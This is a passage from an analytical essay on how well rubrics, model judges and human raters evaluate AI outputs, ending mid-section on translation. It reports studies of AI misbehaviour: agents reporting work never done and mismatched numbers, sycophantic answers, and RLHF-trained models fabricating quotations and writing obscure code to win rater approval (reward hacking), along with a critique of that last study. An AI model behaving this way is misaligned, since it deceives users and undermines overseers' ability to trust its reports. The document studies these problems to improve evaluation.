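On school essays, scoring separate criteria mostly worked better than giving an overall score when the overall rubric was complicated, and mostly worse when it was simple. GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554 when it was given context and three marked essays and judged each criterion in a separate request. This fits Jonsson and Svingby's finding about examples. Huynh and colleagues also found that experts' overall scores and their own yes/no answers had a tau correlation of only 0.534, so a judge that matched one perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

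### Five verdicts on the same answer

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a judge check each answer five times against each criterion during training. On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criterion-level signals were unstable, meaning the verdict varied across checks.

Training amplifies this noise. Suppose two answers about ibuprofen explain the bleeding risk equally well, and a judge asked whether each one "explains the bleeding risk clearly" is equally likely to say yes or no. One round of judging will give them different verdicts half the time. GRPO, which rewards answers for scoring higher than others in their group, will then push the policy toward whichever got the yes. A developer who sees only one verdict per answer can't tell whether the difference is real.

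Repeating the verdict helps to separate the two. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the share of variation in the average of K verdicts that reflects real differences between answers is

reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.3, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.30, the average of five 0.68, and the average of seven 0.75. A "real" difference here means only one that the judge would see again.

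Yin and colleagues dropped criteria that the judge applied unreliably. For each criterion, they used the judge's verdicts on 16 answers to estimate the probability that reliability was at least one half. If that probability was below a threshold, the criterion didn't count toward the reward for that prompt. They kept criteria when there was too little evidence, and a developer can choose to keep an important criterion even if the judge applies it erratically. That exception is important because a judge may find dangerous claims hard to assess.

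They compared this with a version that averaged the same five verdicts but dropped nothing. On HealthBench, the filter raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 49.7% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.7% to 74.3%. Both models also improved on PRBench and on a third set of professional tasks. Using seven verdicts instead of five required 40% more judge calls and barely improved the results. As with Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench, a physician might see less improvement than the scores suggest.

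A simpler way to make the judge consistent was to have it always give its most likely response instead of sampling one. This made its verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with human experts by more than 15% compared with letting the judge reason at length, so a developer who measured only consistency would have chosen the worse judge.

The filter has the same weakness. If the judge accepts the false line about a full meal all five times, its verdict is perfectly stable, and the procedure won't flag the error.

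### Errors that raters share

More raters help only with the errors they don't share. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone is a little impressed by length. The error variance of the average of n raters is

0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / n.

For ten raters, that comes to 0.37. It would be 0.10 if their errors were independent, so these ten are worth fewer than three independent raters. For a hundred raters it is 0.307, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.3.

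A rubric can reduce the errors particular to each rater while increasing the errors that raters share. In an invented example, a rubric cuts each rater's error variance from 1 to 0.6 by removing personal quirks, but raises the correlation between raters' errors from 0.3 to 0.8 because everyone now uses the same badly chosen weights. The error variance of the average of ten ratings then rises from 0.37 to 0.49, even though each single rating is more accurate. The raters also agree much more, which would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only agreement. *JudgmentBench* reports a similar pattern, in which comparisons led by a moderate margin on single judgments and by a much larger one after pooling.

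Holistic raters share errors too. In the follow-up on length, lawyers favored the excellent draft 70.3% of the time. If 17 lawyers judged independently at that rate, the majority would pick it in about 97% of cases. After the lengths were reversed, the rate was 43.7%, and the majority would pick it in only 30% of cases. If the excellent drafts were still better, adding lawyers would make the majority wrong more often.

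Model judges are especially prone to sharing errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models from different companies with Jev, a cheaper model that picks from a fixed set of answers without writing an explanation. On the criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers had expected such different designs to make different mistakes. The companies' more expensive models also repeated the errors.

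On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. Some of that gap may come from noisy human labels. On six of the seven sets, Jev and the language models also gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. Uniform strictness does little harm when only the order of outputs matters. It is more harmful when judges make the same mistake on the same answer, and adding another model seldom corrects it. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed Jev's least certain verdicts to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best cutoff chosen in hindsight.

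## How much expert judgment can be written down

A rubric may leave out something a pharmacist notices because the pharmacist can't put it into words, or because nobody thought of it when the rubric was written. The false line about a full meal is an example of the second case, since it is easy to describe once someone has read it. A developer can add overlooked criteria later, but has to collect overall verdicts to capture what people can't describe.

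Polanyi and Sadler argued that no list captures all of a person's judgment, but neither measured how much is lost. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues published estimates for seven fields.

### Programs, criteria and a trained model

Spangher and colleagues collected choices that people had already made for their own reasons instead of hiring raters. These choices include which code changes a project's maintainers merged, which papers a conference accepted and which jokes Reddit users upvoted. The collection holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, but only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, such as the number of likes on a tweet. The researchers divided the material into 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. Their main comparisons use 28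 tasks.

For each task they built three predictors of which texts people had chosen. The simplest used only programs, which can check whether a code change fixes a failing test or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second added written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for stories, and a language model scored every text on each criterion. The third, which they call the full model, was a language model (Llama-3.1-8B) trained directly on the texts and people's choices, without instructions about what to look for. In most cases it also received the criterion scores as input.

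The criteria came from automated searches in which language models compared chosen and rejected texts and proposed differences between them. The searches also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

Spangher and colleagues scored each predictor by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen text above a randomly drawn rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The share of predictable preference that people can put into words is then

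articulated share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

Whatever remains is the articulability gap, expressed as a share.

One of the tasks uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for stories and others write them. The data contain 48,040 stories with many upvotes and the same number with few. Programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609, programs and criteria 0.665, and the full model 0.792. The articulated share is therefore

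(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%.

Programs alone account for 37%. The remaining 43% is the gap.

Spangher and colleagues had both models rank 22 stories about a necromancer. The criteria-based model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and got top marks for escalation and payoff. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got top marks for voice and none for escalation. Each model ranked the other's top choice around tenth. No reader had judged these stories, so the example can't show which model ranked them better. On stories that Reddit users had voted on, when the models chose different stories for the same prompt, the users' favorite was the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's. For highly cited papers, the ratio was 4.4.

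### Criteria that nobody has found yet

A gap could simply mean that the search for criteria stopped too soon. Spangher and colleagues estimated what further searching would add with a method that biologists use for species they haven't seen. If a new expedition keeps finding unfamiliar beetles, many more are probably out there. Applied to criteria, the estimate is

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ),

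where G is how much the latest round of searching raised the AUC and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose a round raises the AUC by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals are new. Undiscovered criteria should then add at most 0.006 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.004.

The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so it could fail if a rare criterion matters a great deal. Spangher and colleagues tested the assumption by cutting seven searches short at 30 different points, and later gains stayed within the estimate every time. This result is reassuring for average preferences but less so for a medical rubric, where the missing criterion may matter in only one answer out of a thousand.

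For stories, searching for more criteria would have added little. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was leveling off at 0.668. Other tasks are much less settled. For press releases that news outlets picked up, the BBC's most-read articles, papers selected for spotlights or talks, and jokes that a television show's staff picked, the estimated gain from undiscovered criteria is larger than the gap between the known criteria and the full model, so undiscovered criteria could account for the whole gap.

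### Which fields and whose preferences

The gap varied widely between fields. These averages cover 19 of the tasks:

| Field | Average share of preference missed by criteria |
|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 39% |
| Creative writing | 39% |
| Humor | 15% |
| Code | 14% |
| Public comments on regulations | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

Some tasks had much larger gaps than their field's average, up to 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics. Specialist vocabulary didn't explain the differences between fields, since the average gap is small in mathematics, which is full of jargon, and large in fiction, which has little. Spangher and colleagues suggest that peer review is hard to put into words because small research communities set its standards and newcomers learn them by taking part.

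Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in Reddit's joke votes, although the researchers had expected humor to be among the hardest fields. The two strongest criteria were whether a joke was likely to spread and whether it misdirected the listener before the reveal. Programs can't easily check such criteria, and they captured far less, typically about 30% across the humor tasks.

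The humor result depends on who applies the criteria. Like the museum rubric's item on intrigue and mystery, the criterion "likely to spread" works only for a judge who can already recognize that quality. The language model that scored the jokes had presumably learned from its training data what people find funny enough to repeat. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on the judge.

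Experts' selections were easier to put into words than crowds' votes. Within academia, written criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for papers that conferences singled out, 61% for acceptance, and 58% for citations. Across the 28 tasks, the gap left by written criteria tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). One explanation is that editors and prize committees have to defend their choices and so rely on reasons they can state, whereas Reddit users don't have to justify their upvotes. Spangher and colleagues connect the pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, norms that a group shares and keeps changing, so no written version stays accurate.

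The contrast looks starkest in fiction, where the study found a 43% gap for Reddit upvotes and none for an annual list of the 50 best very short stories. But neither the criteria nor the full model predicted the editors' choices well, with AUCs of only 0.605 and 0.593 respectively. The full model also had just 1,568 stories to learn from, compared with 96,080 for the upvotes, so the missing gap may mean only that the model failed to learn the editors' taste. Spangher and colleagues checked whether tasks that are harder to predict generally have smaller relative gaps, and found that they don't. On two tasks where they varied the amount of training data, though, the full model kept improving with more data, and its lead over the criteria grew slightly.

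### What the gap may contain

Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge, which they don't claim to have measured. Better-worded prompts for the criteria added at most 0.05 to the AUC on any task, and a hypothetical ideal judge added at most 0.031. More flexible ways of combining the criterion scores added nothing. Two people read 50 texts per task that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They noticed clear writing, surprising turns and novelty, but turning such observations into criteria never narrowed the gap by more than 0.025.

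No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows a field might write criteria that the automated searches missed. Their figures are therefore estimates of what current models can put into words and apply, and a good fiction editor might do better.

The choices are also an imperfect guide to quality. Citations measure attention, and a maintainer may reject good code because the project has other priorities. Spangher and colleagues compared the criteria that predicted citations with those that predicted prizes and found only weak agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This shows that popularity and expert esteem differ, but not that either one measures quality. Each paper had several reviewers, so they could check more directly whether peer-review decisions were mostly noise. The average recommendation of half the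 reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, well above the full model's 0.777, which shows that reviewers do share a standard and that the full model had learned only part of it.

The most serious problem is that a trained model can rely on cues that shouldn't count. On a question-and-answer site, for example, an answer's position helps predict its votes. To find such cues, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of each text and checked whether a criterion was still predictive. If it was, it was measuring something like length or vocabulary. They also compared texts within the same period, topic or length range to see whether a criterion's predictive power disappeared. Finally, they asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances.

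They tested this audit by planting a false cue. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, then wrote a criterion, "typographic closure after the punchline", that detected the mark but sounded like advice on craft. The audit flagged the planted criterion and cleared all 112 genuine ones. But in a set of 68 features that the audit classed as spurious, the statistical tests alone flagged only six. The other 62 classifications depended on a language model's judgment about what should count.

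Removing the spurious features shrank many of the gaps. For stories, the full model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which raises the articulated share from 57% to about 70%. For paper acceptance, it fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's 0.668. Of 13 tasks corrected this way, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three, and in one of those the lead was within the margin of error. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten uninformative because the correction also removes real differences in quality. If longer stories tend to be better, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the effect of good writing.

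That defense is reasonable, but it leaves most of the gaps unproven. The two clear leads are for story upvotes and citations. For citations, the corrected lead is 0.049, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that undiscovered criteria could account for more than 0.05. Only the story task passes both tests comfortably. The evidence that written criteria miss some shared preference is therefore good for popular fiction but much weaker for the professional work that most developers care about.

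The correction also shows that even a model trained on overall choices needs some written rules. One feature that Spangher and colleagues removed from the peer-review data was unidiomatic English. An editor might think clear English is part of a good paper, while an author from another country might call it an unfair advantage. A model trained on reviewers' choices will reward clear English unless someone decides it shouldn't count and writes that rule down.

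### Criteria drift

People form some of their criteria only after they have started grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for checking a language model's outputs and asks the user to grade some of them. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria for new kinds of bad output and reinterpret existing ones to fit what the model actually did. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

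Suppose a pharmacist starts with the criterion "names a safer alternative" and then reads an answer that recommends aspirin. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding, so the pharmacist rewrites the criterion to exclude it. Any earlier answer that got credit for aspirin now has the wrong score. If several pharmacists are grading at once, some will have made the change and others won't, so they will seem to disagree about the answers when they are using different rubrics.

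With only nine participants, the study can show that drift happens but not how common it is, or whether the revised criteria were better than the originals. Someone might also loosen a criterion just because the model keeps failing it. Still, drift happens more because people work out some criteria only while grading than because they can't put them into words. The pharmacist, for example, could explain the change about aspirin in one sentence. A developer can deal with much of the drift by having experts grade a sample of answers, settle the criteria and then regrade the sample. This works less well when training keeps changing what the model writes.

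### Who writes the rubric

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well criteria work when the people writing them haven't seen any answers. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had marked the better one, favoring pairs that were hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators with experience in the relevant subjects wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each request. Two annotators worked separately on every rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on.

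For 100 of the pairs, two people chose the better answer using either these rubrics or rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini did the same task:

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the generated rubrics were of little use to either people or the model. The main difficulty was deciding what to check, since replacing these rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by about 30 points for both, while replacing the model with people improved it by less than 10.

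Nobody in this test judged without a rubric, so the results don't show whether the human-written rubrics helped people or the generated ones misled them. The original labels came from human preferences, so people might have done well without a rubric. The sample is also small, and the pairs are harder than usual because Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where appearances mislead.

One request was for Java code that would convert any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases". No reasonable program can do that. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this, state which cases it would cover and write code for those. The generated rubric required a particular software library and design pattern, and treated "all the cases" as a requirement. It favored an answer that offered a partial converter and falsely claimed it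 was complete over one that explained the problem and proposed a limited version.

Another user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated one rewarded correct arithmetic based on an invented rate of 3%.

The missing criteria in both examples are easy to write down, and people wrote them without seeing any answers. They also concern a fault that raters often miss, a confident answer to a question that has no good answer. The methods for generating rubrics were poor at identifying which criteria mattered. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human-written rubric, and the method with the best coverage recovered only about 54% of the human items. Generating more criteria or revising them repeatedly didn't help. One Gemini model chose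 correctly 75% of the time with just two items picked at random from the human-written rubric, compared with 58% with a full rubric it had generated.

In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, the model-written rubrics that matched physicians' rubrics were written using a reference answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models had only the request. Meta's learned rubrics also improved when a model could study good human work. A developer that can't get experts to write criteria may therefore get most of the benefit by asking them for examples, although neither result shows that this would work for requests with a false premise. The models in *RubricBench* are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when a request can't be met.

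### Work that passes and experts who object

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts set the standard and then read the work. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their statements into detailed instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. Some edits made a vague standard exact. For example, one required a method to win on at least four of five test functions instead of a "vast majority" of them.

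Nine AI agents then each wrote 15 papers, one per topic. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty part of the rubric, often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that didn't match its records.

To check the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists three papers each, without saying which agent had written them, and asked for criticisms. They then counted how many criticisms the rubric addressed and how often the model judge had reached the same conclusion. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of criticisms that the whole system caught:

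| What the scientists were asked | Criticisms | Rubric addressed it | Judge agreed, if addressed | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the scientists had set the goals themselves and nearly every paper fell short, so a judge could agree with them by being strict. The comparison also counts only the scientists' complaints, so it can't show how often the rubric failed something they would have accepted. But the drop to 48% is large, and it is on the question closest to an overall verdict.

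One of the missed criticisms concerned a paper on modeling the forces between atoms in metals. The scientist objected that it summarized earlier research without showing how that research had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, one on whether published work supported the method's motivation and one on how seriously the paper engaged with that work. The judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several others by name. The scientist questioned whether those comparisons explained anything, without disputing the comparisons themselves.

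The scientist easily put this objection into words, and the rubric already covered the subject, but the judge misread the paper. A clearer criterion might help, such as "explains which weakness of earlier methods led to this design", but a judge could still mistake a list of weaknesses for an explanation. Another scientist complained that a paper did not "tell a story", which is harder to turn into something a judge could check.

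People have trouble applying written rules too. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

In software, expert reviewers often object to problems that automatic tests don't check for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it was ready to merge. Fixing the code that passed would have taken a person 26 minutes on average. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's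 rules.

METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked maintainers of projects in a well-known coding benchmark to review AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and they could not respond to the reviewers' comments as a human programmer normally would.

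These results show that passing tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval, but they provide less evidence about rubrics. "Includes tests for the new code" and "follows the project's formatting rules" are good criteria that a model judge could apply, and projects often publish rules like these for contributors. Spangher and colleagues' provisional figures for merged code changes are consistent with this. Programs alone captured about 26% of what the full model could predict about maintainers' decisions, compared with 72% for programs and written criteria together.

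## Which method catches answers that are persuasive but wrong

An answer that is fluent, thorough and false is harder to catch than a badly documented code change, whose flaws a maintainer can usually see by reading it. Raters miss many such answers whether they give an overall verdict or follow a rubric, and being able to check the claim seems to help most. A rubric can remind a rater to ask whether a full meal makes ibuprofen safe for someone on a blood thinner, but the rater still has to know or find the answer unless the rubric's author included it.

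### Cues that stand in for truth

A rater can judge how an answer reads in seconds, but finding out whether it is true may take an hour and specialist training, for example in pharmacology. A rater who only has to give an overall verdict can skip the checking and go by fluency, length, confidence, or how well the answer fits what they already believe, and no one can tell from the verdict whether they checked.

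Going by such cues is often sensible. Suppose that 80% of the confident answers a rater has met were right, and 60% of the hesitant ones. Given one of each, and knowing that exactly one is right, the rater should bet on the confident one, which will be right with probability

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

The bet stops paying once a model sounds confident about everything, and a developer can bring that about with one sentence of instructions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did so on purpose. They gave models hidden instructions to write in different tones, including an authoritative one and a cautious one, and collected 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked which outputs contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates:

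| Tone requested | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, which actually had the most. The sample had only about 60 outputs per tone, and the researchers concede that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, so the true rates are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is probably too large for these limitations to explain.

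These crowdworkers were answering a yes/no question about a single criterion, not giving an overall verdict, and their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They probably seldom did, because the job paid £0.60 for checking two outputs for seven kinds of error and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. They also missed most cases in which an output misrepresented material in the request, such as the article to be summarized, although that text was in front of them. In the authoritative group, they reported this error in 2.6% of outputs, while the researchers reported it in 19.3%.

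Overall scores don't solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in 900 outputs and another group score the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may care less about factual errors, but the experiment with tone suggests they often didn't notice them.

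The halo effect appeared here too. The researchers mixed in outputs that models had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these down for irrelevance, but also for factual errors, even though an irrelevant answer can be true.

Going through the list did change people's verdicts. Raters who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors they had marked more closely than other raters' scores did. So a list can make raters give more weight to factual errors, but only to those they find.

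### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the person with the headache had written, "I've heard it's fine if I eat first." Answer A would then look even better to them, because its false claim confirms what they said. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling people what they want to hear.

To find out whether human ratings encourage it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A simple formula then predicted the raters' choices:

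P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of weight × feature difference).

A model that predicted raters' preferences from features of the answers was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

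The same researchers then tested whether people would prefer the truth to a convincing falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with it, and a reward model picked the best. Five crowdworkers compared that answer with one that explained why the misconception was wrong. The crowdworkers had no internet access, and none was the user who held the false belief. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

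The reward model behind Claude 2 did worse, rating the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. This test was close to a worst case, because the researchers had searched thousands of sycophantic answers for the most persuasive one. Even so, it shows that a true answer may need to be well argued to be rated above a persuasive false one.

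Later evidence suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weaker and more uneven than this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a model judge whether the claims users made were valid and how far each answer went along with them. They did this for three sets of human choices and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

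| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement in these data comes from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored answers that endorsed bad moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored answers that resisted them. All three datasets record overall preferences, so the level of sycophancy in holistic judgment varies with who the raters are, what they are judging and how they are asked. Nobody trained a model on the choices in this part of the study, so it can't show how much of a preference a model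 would learn.

People may also fail to recognize sycophancy directed at them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Style on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by such votes. Visitors type a request, see two anonymous answers and pick one, and the Bradley-Terry rule turns the choices into a ranking. The research group behind it, LMSYS, wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), it tried correcting for length and formatting. The correction adds a term for style to the rule:

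P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + w × (style of A − style of B)).

If two models are equally good, but one writes answers that are longer by one unit of style, and w is 0.4, the wordier model wins 60% of the time. A leaderboard would rank that model as stronger unless it included the extra term, which attributes the advantage to length.

Arena, as the site is now called, reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. When models later became more emotionally expressive, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). A rival leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for how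 long the answer takes to load, which isn't a property of the text.

These corrections may remove some real differences in quality, as with length in *JudgmentBench*. They also don't show which answers are true. Two answers with the same length and formatting get no correction, even if one is confidently wrong.

Ratings can depend on what people heard about a model before using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a page that described the model accurately or as a stronger or weaker one. People who expected a strong model rated it higher at the start, and the gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not the description. How much a person's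 opinion changed was related to whether the model had met their expectations and how much more confident they felt working with it, but not significantly to the quality of their work.

Morabito and colleagues think leaderboard votes have the same problem. Their study supports this only indirectly, because participants knew the model's supposed name and filled in questionnaires about it, while Arena's visitors compare anonymous answers. The study is stronger evidence about surveys that ask people how good their company's chatbot is.

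### Did training teach models to mislead raters?

If raters reward answers that look right, training on their ratings might teach a model to produce answers that look right even when they are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened with a standard training method and no intention to deceive. The result became well known, but another group later found serious problems with part of the experiment.

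In one of the two tasks, reading comprehension, a model received a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 to imitate examples, then trained it further with one of two reward models. One was trained to imitate human ratings of arguments about these stories, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

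The other task was competitive programming. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how programmers check code. Programmers typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The researchers used a full set of tests, 34 on average, to determine whether a program was correct.

The raters were 35 experienced readers hired online, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they approved:

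| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Readers judged the trained model's wrong answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. The model invented convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program was better, passing 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to catch because it failed the first test its rater tried.

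### What the critics found

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to the code.

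The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, so the policy usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It therefore couldn't recognize the right answer and could only reward how plausible the argument sounded.

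The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the story available, answering correctly was apparently an easier way to earn reward than giving persuasive wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters can't read a long text to check every answer either. The paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the paper doesn't mention the truncation, and it presents the setup as ordinary practice, although a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would give it the stories.

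The results in Chandna and colleagues' critique don't support their claim that the missing text fully explains the reward hacking. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so something else they had changed, perhaps the model, must also have mattered. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall. It therefore excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, even though these are close to what Wen and colleagues were worried about.

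They didn't repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. That reward model wasn't given the story either, so the same objection probably applies to it. In the programming experiment, they found that the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't test whether fixing these problems would change the result.

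The human measurements therefore still hold. People approved many more of the wrong answers that the trained models wrote, even in programming, where they could run the code. The claim that ordinary RLHF produced those answers has lost most of its support, at least in the reading task. The programming result is better supported, but its reward was a fixed pair of easy tests, so it shows what happens when someone optimizes against a predictable, shallow check. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measured how strong the incentive is.

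The study did not compare holistic judgment with a rubric. Its raters judged only correctness, with as much effort as the time allowed, and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would work better.

### Better raters or a better list?

Translation offers the closest thing to a test of what helps, because researchers have varied both the raters and the method. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied news texts translated by people and by machines. Crowdworkers and professional translators each gave every sentence an overall score from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals instead marked every error, up to five per sentence, and labeled its type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a hopelessly garbled sentence.

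Some results from English to German:

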